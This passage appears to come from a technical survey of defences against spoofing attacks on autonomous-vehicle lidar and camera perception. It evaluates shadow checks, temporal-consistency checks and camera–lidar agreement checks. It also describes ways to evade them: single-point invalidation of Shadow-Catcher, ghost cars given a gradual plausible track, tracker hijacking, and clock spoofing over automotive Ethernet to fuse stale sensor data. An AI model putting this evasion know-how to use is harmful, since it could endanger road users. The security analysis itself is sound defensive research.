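Hau and colleagues wanted a check that also works for pedestrians. The average labelled pedestrian in KITTI has only 206 points, so an attacker who can spoof 200 points can almost match one. CARLO performs poorly on such small objects. In a test with 200 simulated pedestrians 6 metres ahead, the penetration ratios of real and fake pedestrians overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8. The free-space ratio was zero for most pedestrians, even after Hau and colleagues thinned them to 60 points, because such a small box contains little free space to measure.

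Hau and colleagues checked KITTI objects for shadows by hand and found that 98.9% of the cars had one, but only 91.1% of the pedestrians did. Shadow-Catcher draws lines on the ground from the lidar past the corners of the detected box, and the two outermost lines mark the sides of the shadow. The object's height determines the shadow's length. Hau and colleagues compared several ways of setting the height of this area and got the best results with a slice only 20 centimetres thick above the ground, which excludes overhanging branches and signs.

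The program then scores the points in the slice. Each point gets two weights, one for its position along the shadow and one for its position across it:

$$w_{\text{start}} = 0.5^{\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{x_{\text{start}}}{x_{\text{start}}+x_{\text{end}}}} \qquad w_{\text{mid}} = 0.5^{\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{x_{\text{mid}}}{x_{\text{mid}}+x_{\text{bound}}}}$$

Here $x_{\text{start}}$ and $x_{\text{end}}$ are the point's distances from the near and far ends of the shadow, $x_{\text{mid}}$ and $x_{\text{bound}}$ are its distances from the centre line and the nearer side, and $\alpha$ controls how fast the weights fall. Both weights are 1 for a point on the centre line directly behind the object, and both fall to a minimum, $w_{\text{min}} = 0.5^{1/\alpha}$, at a far corner. The anomaly score averages the products of the two weights over all $T$ points and rescales the result to run from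 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\frac{1}{T}\sum w_{\text{start}}\, w_{\text{mid}} - w_{\text{min}}^2}{1 - w_{\text{min}}^2}$$

A score above 0.2 counts as anomalous.

Hau and colleagues placed ghost cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle, using 200 scans for each type, and deleted the real points that the false ones would have replaced. The method detected 94% of the ghosts and wrongly flagged 6.9% of real objects. Most false alarms occurred when a taller object stood behind the one being tested. Most missed ghosts were in places where the lidar had received no echoes from the road, so the area behind them was already empty. Based on their analysis of point density, the method is limited to about 10 metres with the KITTI lidar, and all the test ghosts were within that distance.

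Shadow-Catcher takes about 4 milliseconds to check a real car and 20 to check a ghost. Hau and colleagues report a speedup of at least 2.17 times over CARLO, but they compare Shadow-Catcher's slowest time, 46.6 milliseconds, with the 100 milliseconds that CARLO's free-space test takes. CARLO seldom runs that test, and its average of 8.5 milliseconds is much closer to Shadow-Catcher's usual times.

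### Points that discredit a real car

An attacker can exploit a check that rejects objects by placing false points behind a real car, so that the check classifies the car as a ghost. This is called an invalidation attack. Hallyburton and colleagues tested it on CARLO by scattering 200 points at random behind real objects. The success rate increased with distance and exceeded 40% at 50 metres.

Shadow-Catcher's score is even easier to raise. It is an average, so it does not depend on the number of points, and a single point on the centre line just behind a car gives the maximum score of 1 if the rest of the shadow is empty. If nine stray points already lay at the far corners, the same point would raise the score only to 0.1, below the threshold. But real shadows are mostly empty, so one well-placed point is usually enough to trigger the first stage.

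Hau and colleagues anticipated this and added a second stage, which runs only after an anomaly. It clusters nearby points in the shadow, then records the number of clusters and the average number of points in each. The road surface produces many dense clusters behind a ghost, but there should be few or none behind a real car under attack. In their data, 86.2% of real shadows contained no clusters, compared with 4.4% of ghost shadows. A classifier trained on these measures separated the two groups with about 96% accuracy.

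They then considered an attacker who knows the classifier and can place points wherever they do most damage. If the shadow already holds $n_0$ points and the attacker adds $n_p$, the two features must satisfy

$$n_0 + n_p = N_c\,\rho_c,$$

where $N_c$ is the number of clusters and $\rho_c$ their average size. An attacker with 200 points can therefore make ten clusters of 20 or twenty clusters of ten. Hau and colleagues calculated every such combination for budgets of up to 200 points, and the classifier recognised all of them as attacks on a real object. An attacker would need at least 200 points to succeed, which leaves no margin above the budget they assumed.

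The calculation also assumes an empty shadow. In the other 13.8% of cases, $n_0$ is above zero and the attacker needs fewer points. The second stage protects only the car's place in the vehicle's list of objects. If the vehicle reacts to the first-stage alarm, for instance by slowing down, one false point can still trigger that reaction.

### Tests by other teams

Hau and colleagues tested Shadow-Catcher with boxes from KITTI's labels and the known positions of the ghosts, whereas a vehicle would have to use a detector's output. Hallyburton and colleagues criticise this choice, and also say that Hau and colleagues tuned their settings on the test data and used only three different clusters. When Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt Shadow-Catcher and ran it on detector output, errors in the boxes made the shadows unreliable, and it caught ghosts less well than Hau and colleagues had reported.

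Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Exorcising "Wraith"*, tested both checks alongside their own method. The method divides the space around the vehicle into columns one metre square and trains a small network to predict, from the points in a column and their distance, whether the column contains part of a real object. It then combines the predictions for the columns inside a detected box by voting. The network can learn that a nearby object should return densely packed points unless something hides it, which is hard to express as a fixed rule.

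They measured what each check costs when there is no attack. Average precision is the standard score for detectors, an average of precision over different levels of recall. These are the results for cars with PointPillars on unaltered KITTI scans, together with the processing time:

| | Average precision | Seconds per scan, detector included |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.3% | 0.060 |
| CARLO, free-space ratio alone | 67.9 to 72.0%, depending on threshold | 2.463 |
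| CARLO, penetration ratio alone | 69.8 to 72.0%, depending on threshold | 0.503 |
| Shadow-Catcher, threshold 0.2 | 50.6% | 0.089 |
| Xiao and colleagues' network | 72.9% | 1.341 |

At the threshold that Hau and colleagues recommend, Shadow-Catcher removed so many real cars that the detector's score fell by more than 20 points. At some other settings it scored slightly above the rival network but removed fewer ghosts. Neither version of CARLO was fast enough for a lidar that turns ten times a second. Sun and colleagues also designed a two-stage version, which would fall between the other two in accuracy and should take little more time than the faster one. The rival network was also too slow until its designers limited it to columns that matter, which reduced the extra time to under 10 milliseconds.

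Xiao and colleagues also tried three kinds of attack. Their network removed at least 70% of the fake cars in most cases, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30% with a similar loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues report 95% for CARLO, one of the earlier defences. Part of the gap comes from the attacks, since two of the three optimised the false points against the detector, and CARLO did better against the one that Sun and colleagues had invented. Xiao and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their own defence was better. The comparison still shows that a detection rate measured on one kind of fake car does not hold for another.

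Xiao and colleagues argue that removing a real car by mistake does less harm than accepting a ghost. In the tracker they describe, which processes 30 frames a second, an object has to appear in six frames before the vehicle starts to track it, but has to be missing for 60 before the vehicle forgets it. Wrongly rejecting a tracked car for a few frames therefore doesn't make the vehicle forget it. The argument is weaker if the cause persists, as when a van parked behind the car being checked puts points into the car's shadow in every frame.

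### Finding hidden cars from their shadows

CARLO and Shadow-Catcher can only check objects that the detector has reported, so they cannot catch a hiding attack, which leaves no box to inspect. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau, Demetriou and Lupu, 2022) starts with the shadows instead. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, lists all three methods as defences that work with any detector.

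The software examines a strip 10 metres wide and 30 metres long in front of the vehicle. It divides a thin layer at ground level into cells 30 centimetres wide and groups the empty ones into shadows. For each empty cell, it collects the points between that cell and the lidar, since one of them must belong to whatever blocked the beam. If those points fall inside a box the detector has reported, the software treats the shadow as explained. It groups the remaining points into clusters and counts each cluster as an unreported obstacle.

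In 7,480 KITTI scans, the software matched shadows to 10,259 of 10,426 labelled objects (98.4%). The missed objects were near the edge of the strip it searched, so their shadows fell outside it. The software placed the near edge of an obstacle 1.8 metres from its true position on average, but it could not tell a car from a post. Its false positive rate was 11.9%, mostly because of road dividers and traffic lights. These are real objects that KITTI does not label, but a vehicle using the method as an attack alarm would have to ignore them. One scan took 36.5 seconds to process, hundreds of times too long for driving, so Hau, Demetriou and Lupu suggest using the software to analyse recordings afterwards.

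The researchers simulated an attack by deleting an object's label and leaving its points untouched. This is a fair model of a specially shaped object that confuses the detector but still reflects the laser, though a poor model of the broken-down car on the city street, whose points the attacker has removed. *You Can't See Me* (2022), which introduced a point-removal attack, includes a reconstruction of the shadow search. The reconstruction matched 92.9% of objects on unaltered KITTI scans but failed under the attack, because the search needs some points in front of the shadow to reveal the obstacle and the attack leaves none. An attacker could also fill the shadow with false points, a case Hau, Demetriou and Lupu left for later work.

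Lidar often receives no echo from parts of the road, as was already clear from the ghosts that Shadow-Catcher missed. An alarm on every empty patch of road with nothing in front of it would therefore also go off on scans with no attack.

### What pasted points leave out

In all of these experiments, software put the false points exactly where the researchers wanted them, and nobody aimed a laser at a moving car. Sun and colleagues moved each point onto the nearest real beam direction, so the pasted clusters fit the lidar's geometry. They also distorted the clusters to imitate poor aim, and the attack still succeeded about 70% of the time when the error reached roughly 10 centimetres. But they produced only two finely controlled clusters with an actual laser, of 140 and 47 points, and recorded these in the laboratory before adding them to KITTI.

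Sun and colleagues measured the point budget, the number of points an attacker can spoof, on a 16-beam lidar but applied it to scans from a 64-beam lidar. An attacker might control more or fewer points on the denser sensor, and the results of CARLO and Shadow-Catcher depend heavily on that number.

Sun and colleagues set CARLO's thresholds on spoofed vehicles generated from a computer model of a car, and half of the spoofed vehicles in their tests came from the same model. The scans were different, but the shared model probably makes the detection rate higher than it would be against an unfamiliar attacker. The false alarm figures apply only to KITTI's daytime driving.

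Tests with pasted points also can't show how a vehicle would respond. Each scan is judged separately, so an attack counts as a success if the detector accepts the ghost once, whether or not the vehicle would have braked. Xiao and colleagues partly tested the vehicle's response in a driving simulator with Baidu's Apollo software. Without a defence, ghosts fooled the detector in 53.7% of attempts. The researchers then took ghosts that had fooled it for at least one frame and replayed them in 15 drives, and the simulated car braked hard in two.

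## Dataset tests of motion and tracking over time

A check on a single scan can only find faults in a ghost's shape or surroundings, but one across several scans can also use the ghost's history. Like a tracker, the software predicts where each known object or point should be now, then looks for sudden appearances, disappearances and movements impossible for that kind of object.

### A ghost that keeps its distance

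Suppose the vehicle on the city street brakes from 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) at 6 metres per second squared, while a ghost made with a fixed pulse delay stays 30 metres ahead of it. After $t$ seconds the vehicle has covered $13.9t - 3t^2$ metres.

| Time (s) | Vehicle's speed (m/s) | Distance to a parked car (m) | Distance to the ghost (m) | Ghost's implied speed over the road (m/s) |
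|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 30.0 | 30 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | 10.9 | 23.8 | 30 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 19.1 | 30 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 14.2 | 30 | 1.9 |
| 2.3 | 0 | 13.9 | 30 | 0 |

By the time the vehicle stops, the ghost appears to have driven 16.1 metres along the road. A limit on speed or acceleration does not flag this motion, because a real car travelling at 50 km/h could brake at the same rate. The ghost is suspicious because its speed exactly matches the vehicle's own, a match that two real drivers would keep up only briefly, as when they brake together for a red light.

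A fixed-delay ghost is also a poor way to cause hard braking. The danger lies mostly in the first few scans, before the tracker has estimated the ghost's speed. After that, the ghost appears as a car more than two seconds ahead moving as fast as the vehicle, so the planner is unlikely to brake hard. To imitate a parked car, the attacker has to shorten the delay as the vehicle approaches, by about 9 nanoseconds per scan at 50 kilometres per hour. If the attacker assumes constant speed but the vehicle brakes as above, the ghost's position along the road becomes $30 - 3t^2$. After one second the supposedly parked car has moved 3 metres backwards and is reversing at 22 kilometres per hour.

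### Objects and points without a history

3D-TC2 looks for objects that appear suddenly, using the current lidar scan and, by default, the 20 before it. A network called MotionNet uses the earlier scans to predict a top-down map of the present, and labels each cell as vehicle, bike, pedestrian, other object or background. An ordinary detector (PointPillars or SECOND) draws labeled boxes around objects in the current scan. The software flags an object if the most common map label inside its box differs from the detector's label. The box around a ghost that has just appeared should cover mostly background cells.

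*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* tests 3D-TC2, a spoofing detector, on 362 frames from the small trial version of nuScenes, each with one ghost object added 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle. The object detector PointPillars detected 353 of the ghost cars, and 3D-TC2 flagged 348 of those (98.6%). With SECOND as the object detector, it flagged 343 of 349. The rates for ghost pedestrians were much lower, at 57% with PointPillars and 47% with SECOND.

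The researchers give no separate false alarm rate. They report a recall of about 92% for cars and say it measures how well the check identifies both spoofed and genuine objects, but they do not explain how they calculated it. On unaltered scans, MotionNet agreed with the detectors on 81 to 86% of the cells inside car boxes, but on only 53 to 58% for pedestrians and under 10% for cyclists. A majority rule would therefore flag most real cyclists as ghosts, so the 95% detection rate for ghost cyclists with PointPillars is little evidence that the check can tell them from real ones.

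The reported speed of 41 scans a second is also partly an estimate. The 24 milliseconds per scan combine a measured 5 milliseconds for the check with the running time published by MotionNet's designers, and the total holds only if the detector runs in parallel. The detector, SECOND, takes 50 milliseconds by itself, which would keep the whole system below 20 scans a second.

ADoPT does without boxes, because a detector may draw them badly. For each point $p$ in the earlier scan $P$, it looks for a movement $f_p$ that carries the point onto the new scan $Q$. Cho and colleagues find these movements by minimising the sum of two terms. One is the Chamfer distance, which in its usual form is

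$$\sum_{p \in P} \min_{q \in Q} \lVert p + f_p - q \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_{q \in Q} \min_{p \in P} \lVert p + f_p - q \rVert^2.$$

One term is small when every moved point lands near a new one and every new point has a moved one nearby. The other makes the points of an object move together, because otherwise the calculation could account for a ghost by moving unrelated road points into its shape. A clustering program then groups neighbouring points, and the software looks for clusters made entirely of points without a history. On nuScenes, this method gave the per-frame detection rate above 85% and false alarm rate below 10% mentioned earlier.

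### Motion that does not fit the label

Man, Muller and colleagues designed PercepGuard (*That Person Moves Like A Car*) to detect attacks that disguise a real car as a person so that the vehicle behind brakes on a motorway. Its input is the object's track in the image, a sequence of boxes, each with a centre position, height and width. A recurrent neural network, which reads the sequence one step at a time, classifies the object from this track alone. The software raises an alarm if this class differs from the detector's label after at least five frames.

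Man and colleagues trained and tested the network on BDD100K, a collection of real driving videos. It raised a false alarm on 5% of genuine tracks. They then digitally added optimised patches to the videos. When attackers did not know about the check, the network detected at least 99.6% of the misclassified cars. An adaptive attacker, who also optimised the patch to change the shape of the box, reduced the detection rate to 85.7% with the largest patch, 60 pixels square in an image of 416 by 416. If the attacker could project light over everything except the sky, the rate fell to 42.4%.

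To make evasion harder, Man and colleagues gave the network the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed. An upright box that stays in the middle of the image could be a pedestrian if the vehicle is standing still, but not if it is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour. They tested this version on recordings from the driving simulator Carla, again with 60-pixel patches and an adaptive attacker:

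| Sensors the attacker controls | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera and wheel-speed sensor | 85.3% |
| All three | 72.7% |

Lidar adds little because the network can already infer relative speed from the changing size of the box. The vehicle's own speed is independent evidence, and an attacker has to get within centimetres of the vehicle to falsify it. The improvement from 85.7 to 99.4% is less certain than it looks because one figure comes from real videos and the other from simulated ones. The false alarm rate on the simulated recordings was about 8%, so no single test produced the paper's headline combination of 5% false alarms and 99% detection under adaptive attack.

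Man and colleagues also drove behind a vehicle with a 40-inch screen on its back and used a projector in other runs. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses happened at 2 miles per hour, a speed at which a car moves like a pedestrian. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), in which another team proposes a rival defence, reports a weaker result for PercepGuard, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) of 0.781 on the paper's own set of 147 attacked sequences. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would score about 0.97 on equal numbers of attacked and genuine tracks.

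*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to several kinds of evidence. The software turns the camera's two-dimensional boxes into three-dimensional ones and estimates each object's speed and acceleration. It then scores every possible label on the object's size, surface texture, behaviour over time and interaction with its neighbours. If someone disguises a car as a person, it is still the size of a car, and the driver behind still keeps the distance they would from a car. A conditional random field, a statistical model that labels connected objects jointly, chooses the set of labels with the highest total score. If a chosen label differs from the detector's, the software treats this as an attack and replaces the detector's label with its own.

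In tests on nuScenes, KITTI, Carla recordings and real drives, PhySense detected and corrected over 99% of misclassified objects. That figure does not measure how often it flags correct labels as wrong. Yu and colleagues also tested it against adaptive attackers and describe it as "not bulletproof", though harder to evade than a check on one feature. They report that performance dropped slightly when objects blocked one another. The first version took about 70 milliseconds per frame, over half of it for texture, before they split the work across processor cores.

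All these tests concern labels. *Spatiotemporal Consistency* (Muller, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of PercepGuard's designers, presents consistency over space and time as a universal defence, a much broader claim than the PercepGuard experiments support. PercepGuard would find no inconsistency to flag in a lidar ghost that is labelled as a car and moves like one.

### Following points in the camera image

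*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) aims to detect ghosts, hidden objects and wrong labels with one calculation. The software picks out keypoints in each camera image, mostly corners and edges that it can find again in the next one. It calculates each keypoint's position in space from two successive images, then uses the vehicle's motion to predict where the keypoint should appear next. The error is the average distance between the predicted and observed positions.

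For a new obstacle, the software assigns the reported distance to the keypoints inside its box. If nothing is there, the keypoints belong to the road or a distant kerb, so the predictions of their motion are wrong, and an error above 10 raises the alarm. For hidden objects, the rule is reversed. If a box vanishes but its keypoints keep moving as predicted, with an error below 10, the object must still be there. The same applies if a car's label changes to "bird" but its keypoints keep moving as predicted.

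Xu and colleagues connected PhyScout to Baidu's Apollo software in the Carla simulator and altered the messages that pass between Apollo's modules. PhyScout detected every type of attack within 55 to 75 milliseconds, whereas Apollo took 208 milliseconds to turn false data into a control command. But they had run the same kinds of attack to choose thresholds that separated them from normal driving, so the perfect score is partly a result of the tuning. In a small indoor trial, a robot driving at one metre per second towards printed stop signs flagged all the altered signs and none of the normal ones.

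In their adaptive tests, they tried to raise the error. On a KITTI image, an attacker had to move more than 62% of the keypoints to affect the result, and optimised patches up to 96 pixels square left the average error below 5. Raising the error could trigger a false ghost alarm or suppress the alarm for a hidden car. A ghost needs a low error to pass the check, and they did not test attacks that try to lower it. PhyScout also treats the camera as fully trusted, and Xu and colleagues exclude large changes to the scene, heavy fog and very dim light.

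*AD$^2$* (2026), a newer proposal, does not use explicit tracks. It is a learned detector for end-to-end driving systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving decisions. It checks for contradictions between cameras with overlapping views and between successive images. The method needs no list of objects, but it also cannot use the physical limits on how each kind of object moves.

### Real objects that appear suddenly

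A child who steps out from behind a parked van has no history either, so 3D-TC2 would find background cells where the child now stands and flag a real person. A better rule would flag a new object only if the last lidar scan showed that place empty and the object could not have arrived from a hidden area since. Someone running at 5 metres per second covers half a metre between scans a tenth of a second apart, so the software would have to accept any new pedestrian within half a metre of a hidden area. For a car at 15 metres per second, the margin is 1.5 metres. An attacker can exploit this margin by placing the ghost at the edge of a parked van, and on many city streets parked vans line the whole lane.

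Waiting for more frames gives the check better evidence, but the vehicle gets closer in the meantime. If the child appears 15 metres ahead, a vehicle at 50 kilometres per hour gets there in 1.1 seconds. Man and colleagues put PercepGuard's minimum of five frames at 0.17 seconds, assuming a camera that takes 30 images a second. Their test videos had only five images a second, so five frames spanned 0.8 seconds, during which a pedestrian walks over a metre and the vehicle travels 11 metres. At 30 images a second, the pedestrian would move less than 20 centimetres across the five frames, and the published accuracy may not hold for such a short movement.

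Checks on acceleration need even more time. Yu and colleagues calculate it from three successive positions $c$ at a frame rate $f$:

$$a(t) = f^2\left[c(t) - 2c(t - 1/f) + c(t - 2/f)\right]$$

If each position has an independent error $\sigma$, the error in the acceleration $a$ is $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma f^2$. At ten frames a second, a position error of 10 centimetres becomes an acceleration error of about 24 metres per second squared, more than twice the acceleration tyres can produce. Using positions half a second apart reduces the error to about 1 metre per second squared, but the calculation needs a full second of data.

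How long an alarm can wait depends on the tracker. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) argues that a detector's failure matters only if it lasts longer than the tracker keeps a lost object's track, and proposes an alarm that waits for a lasting anomaly. With the tracker that Xiao and colleagues describe, an alarm for a hidden car could wait two seconds, because the tracker keeps the car's track for that long, but an alarm for a ghost has only a fifth of a second before the vehicle starts to track it.

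Requiring several flagged frames in a row to reduce false alarms can cause 3D-TC2 and ADoPT to miss a ghost object. They flag the ghost when it suddenly appears, but after a few scans it is part of the recorded past and the predictions include it, so the flags may stop before an alarm is raised. To prevent this, the software would have to attach the first flag to the object's track and keep it there.

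### Attacks on the tracker

Tracker hijacking corrupts the link between detections and tracks. Suppose a car is parked at the kerb and an attacker shifts its detected box slightly towards the road for a few frames. The tracker treats the shifts as movement and gives the car a sideways speed of, say, 1.5 metres per second. When the attacker stops, the real car's box no longer overlaps the predicted one. With the settings above, the tracker soon starts a second track for the real car but keeps the old one for two seconds. In that time, the old track shows a car rolling 3 metres into the lane, even though the detector reports only the parked one.

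A check on detected boxes, such as 3D-TC2's, has no box to examine during those two seconds because the false car exists only as a prediction. PercepGuard examines tracks, but a false track of a car pulling out slowly from the kerb matches how real cars move. Man and colleagues suggest that their method could still detect hijacking, because a patch moves with the object it is stuck to and an attacker would struggle to keep a false track consistent, but they did not test this. Comparing the track with the raw lidar data would be more direct, because beams that pass through the supposed car's position show that the space is free.

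Muller, Man and colleagues write in *VOGUES* that earlier defences protected only object detection, not tracking. Their method uses pose estimation to locate the parts of an object in an image, then matches these parts to the detected objects. This gives the software evidence about an object that does not depend on its track.

### Building a history gradually

The 3D-TC2 experiment tested the easiest case for a check over time, in which each ghost appeared in only one scan and all earlier scans were clean. 3D-TC2 leaves attacks over successive frames to later work. It also predicts that the check will miss an object hidden from the start, since its absence is consistent across scans.

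An attacker can introduce a false car far away, where a real car returns few points and may come into view at any moment. If the false car first appears 60 metres ahead, travels slightly slower than the vehicle and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, its position doesn't jump and its braking stays within what tyres allow. By the time it is close enough to force hard braking, it has a plausible track. The attacker has to keep the laser aimed at a moving lidar for several seconds and adjust the delay to the vehicle's actual speed, which is much harder than pasting points into a recording. If the attacker manages this, checking the lidar's history no longer exposes the false car, but the camera still shows an empty lane.

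## Dataset tests of camera–lidar agreement and learned mismatch detectors

A false car that moves plausibly from scan to scan can still conflict with the camera image. Developers can check for such conflicts with handwritten rules about boxes or distances, or by training a neural network on matching camera and lidar data and measuring how poorly new data fit.

### Matching lidar boxes to camera boxes

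The simplest rule reuses the matching step of late fusion and raises an alarm when a lidar box or a camera box has no partner. It can also compare labels, since two overlapping boxes with different labels mean that one of the detectors has misclassified the object. Liu and Park (2021), in *Seeing is Not Always Believing*, proposed detecting what they call perception error attacks by testing camera images and lidar data for consistency.

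As described earlier, a vehicle that follows this rule and discards every unmatched lidar box lets an attacker hide a real car by deceiving only the camera. The rule is also weak because many combinations of size and distance produce the same box in the image.

### Comparing distances

Two cameras mounted side by side can supply the missing distance. An object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and the difference in pixels, called the disparity, is

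$$d = \frac{fB}{Z},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the distance between the cameras and $Z$ the distance to the object. With $f = 720$ and $B = 0.54$ metres, close to KITTI's values, an object 30 metres away has a disparity of 13 pixels. An error of one pixel shifts the estimated distance by about 2.3 metres there, by 26 centimetres at 10 metres and by more than 9 metres at 60.

*Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes a check that compares such estimates with lidar. The software produces two disparity maps for one reference image. A neural network estimates the first from the reference image and a second camera's image. The second map comes from the lidar points, which the software projects into the reference image. A related thesis, *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022),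 explains the scoring. The software counts a pixel as inconsistent if the two maps differ by more than a tolerance modelled on KITTI's stereo benchmark, and the disparity error is

$$E = \frac{\text{inconsistent pixels}}{\text{valid pixels}}.$$

The software raises an alarm when $E$ exceeds a threshold chosen from sampled values of the error. In the 2021 experiments on KITTI recordings, the error was above 23% whenever any sensor was under attack.

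The ghost on the city street would create a clear conflict between the two disparity maps. A false point 0.75 metres above the road and 30 metres away has a disparity of 13 pixels. Along the same line of sight, a camera 1.65 metres above the road sees asphalt about 55 metres away, with a disparity of 7 pixels. At that distance, the maps differ by less than 3 pixels for false points within about 40 centimetres of the ground, because the asphalt behind them is only slightly further away.

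The larger problem is that $E$ is a share of the whole image. A KITTI scan has about 120,000 points, of which perhaps 30,000 fall within the camera's view, so a ghost of 200 points can raise $E$ by less than one percentage point. An error of 23% implies an attack that disturbs a large part of the scene, and in the 2021 tests the detection rate varied with the width of the false lidar signal. Computing the share inside each detected box would make a small ghost much easier to detect, though each result would depend on few pixels.

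With one lidar and three cameras, the software can also work out which sensor is wrong. It calculates three disparity errors, all with camera 3 as the reference, and an attack on a sensor raises every error that involves it:

| Sensor under attack | Lidar and camera 1 | Lidar and camera 2 | Cameras 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | low | low | low |
| Lidar | high | high | low |
| Camera 1 | high | low | high |
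| Camera 2 | low | high | high |
| Camera 3 | high | high | high |

If an attacker disturbs the lidar and camera 1 together, all three errors are high, as they are when the attacker disturbs camera 3 alone or any other pair of sensors. The pattern therefore identifies the attacked sensor only if no more than one is under attack, the same limit that Antonante and colleagues' bound gives for four components.

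### Pictures of objects

In this literature, a phantom is a picture that a camera's detector mistakes for a real object. An attacker might project an image of a person onto the road or insert a road sign into the video on a digital billboard. Projected light changes a surface's colour but not its shape, so a lidar still measures the same surface.

An attacker can paint a picture on the road that looks, to a camera 1.65 metres above the road, like a child 1.2 metres tall standing 15 metres ahead. By similar triangles, the picture must stretch along the asphalt from 15 metres to 55. A lidar beam that would have hit a real child's chest, 0.9 metres above the road, instead returns from the asphalt about 31 metres away. A real child 15 metres away would have produced many echoes, so their absence is strong evidence that no child is there.

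Lidar is less useful against a false road sign on a billboard, because real signs are flat too and lidar cannot read what is on them. It can show at most that the sign is part of a much larger panel. Advertisements also make the camera and lidar disagree without any attacker, for instance when a camera's detector draws a box around a person pictured on the side of a bus.

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated phantoms on commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) in *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020). A Tesla Model X braked for a pedestrian they had projected onto the road, and stopped for a road sign they had inserted into a billboard advertisement. A Mobileye 630, a camera-based unit, gave false notifications about projected signs. Neither product has a lidar, so the researchers' countermeasure, GhostBusters, uses only the camera. Four small neural networks judge the detected object by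 its light, surroundings, surface and apparent depth, and the software combines their results. GhostBusters checks for contradictions within one image stream, so it is not a cross-modal check, but it could complement one where lidar provides little evidence, as with signs.

### Genuine data from the wrong moment

Every comparison between camera and lidar assumes that both recorded the same moment. The software that pairs them relies on timestamps. Let $t_C$ be the timestamp on an image and $t_L$ the timestamp on a scan. A common tool in ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, pairs each image with the scan whose timestamp is closest, provided that

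$$|t_C - t_L| \le \tau.$$

Comparing the camera and lidar timestamps, $t_C$ and $t_L$, does not check the contents of the image or scan. Let $u_C$ and $u_L$ be the times at which the sensors actually captured the data. An attacker who falsifies the timestamps can keep $|t_C - t_L|$ small while $|u_C - u_L|$ is large, so the vehicle fuses a current image with an old scan. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) call this attack DejaVu in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. The attack leaves the images and scans unaltered, so a check for artificial data finds none.

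Unlike someone using a laser from the pavement, this attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, perhaps through its diagnostic port, a flaw in its infotainment system or a component altered during manufacture.

A rule based on box overlap may not detect the delay. If the lidar runs half a second late on the city street and the vehicle is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, the lidar data put the broken-down car at 37 metres when it is 30 metres away. The projected lidar box still overlaps the camera's box by about 0.66, above a threshold of 0.5. But a pedestrian crossing at 1.5 metres per second appears 75 centimetres to one side of their true position, and the two boxes may not overlap at all. Shahriar and colleagues argue that PercepGuard and PhyScout would also miss the attack, the first because the old data still show plausible movement and the second because small timing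 errors cause no obvious conflict. They did not run either check.

### What the delays did

Shahriar and colleagues delayed one or both sensors by up to five frames and measured the effect on two detectors that each fuse camera and lidar data within a single network. The scores are mean average precision (mAP) for cars:

| Delay | MVXNet on KITTI | BEVFusion on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
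| Camera one frame late | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| Lidar one frame late | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both one frame late | 9.7 | 9.6 |

When MVXNet's score fell from 84.1 to 9.7, many of the lost detections were probably cars it still detected but placed slightly behind, at their earlier positions. KITTI's usual rule counts a car as found only if the detected box and the true box overlap by at least 70%. A box for a car 4 metres long fails this test if it is shifted 71 centimetres along the car's length. At ten scans a second, a relative speed of about 25 kilometres per hour produces that shift in one frame. Shahriar and colleagues show an example with a five-frame delay in which the boxes move towards the objects' past positions and some objects disappear.

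BEVFusion's scores are almost identical for delays of one frame and five, although cars should have moved about five times as far over the longer delay. The size of the drop in scores may therefore partly reflect how the experiment fed old data to the network.

Shahriar and colleagues also tested a tracker, MMF-JDT, on KITTI. They scored it by multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which falls with missed objects, false objects and confused identities. A camera delay of three frames reduced MOTA from 82.1 to 22.1. An earlier version of the paper gives the full grid of results. MOTA was 80.5 when only the lidar was five frames late and 80.9 when both sensors were. They conclude that tracking depends mainly on the camera. But when both sensors are five frames late, the tracker is working half a second in the past and should place moving cars several metres from their present positions. The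 score hardly changed, so it probably measured how well the two streams matched each other and not how old they were.

### The Ethernet testbed and Autoware

Shahriar and colleagues connected four Raspberry Pi computers through automotive Ethernet to show that an attacker could cause such delays. Two replayed KITTI images and scans ten times a second, one paired them with a tolerance of 0.1 seconds, and one belonged to the attacker. Devices on such a network choose a master clock and set their own clocks by it. The attacker's computer advertised a better clock than the others, so they chose its clock as the master.

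It then set the time back by 0.2 seconds every 0.22 seconds. ROS 2 does not let a sensor publish a message with an earlier timestamp than its last one, so both sensors stopped publishing until their clocks caught up. They resumed at different moments, and the pairing software matched data captured at different times because the timestamps were still within tolerance. The true time difference between paired data stayed below 0.1 seconds before the attack and rose sharply above that afterwards. In the earlier version of the test, Shahriar and colleagues took over the lidar computer instead and added five seconds to the timestamps of 11 scans, with a similar result.

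The driving tests used Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulated district of Tokyo. The attacker recorded lidar scans and replayed them with new timestamps, just before each genuine scan was due. In one run the vehicle missed an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The old scans also disturbed the vehicle's estimate of its own position, and it struck a kerb.

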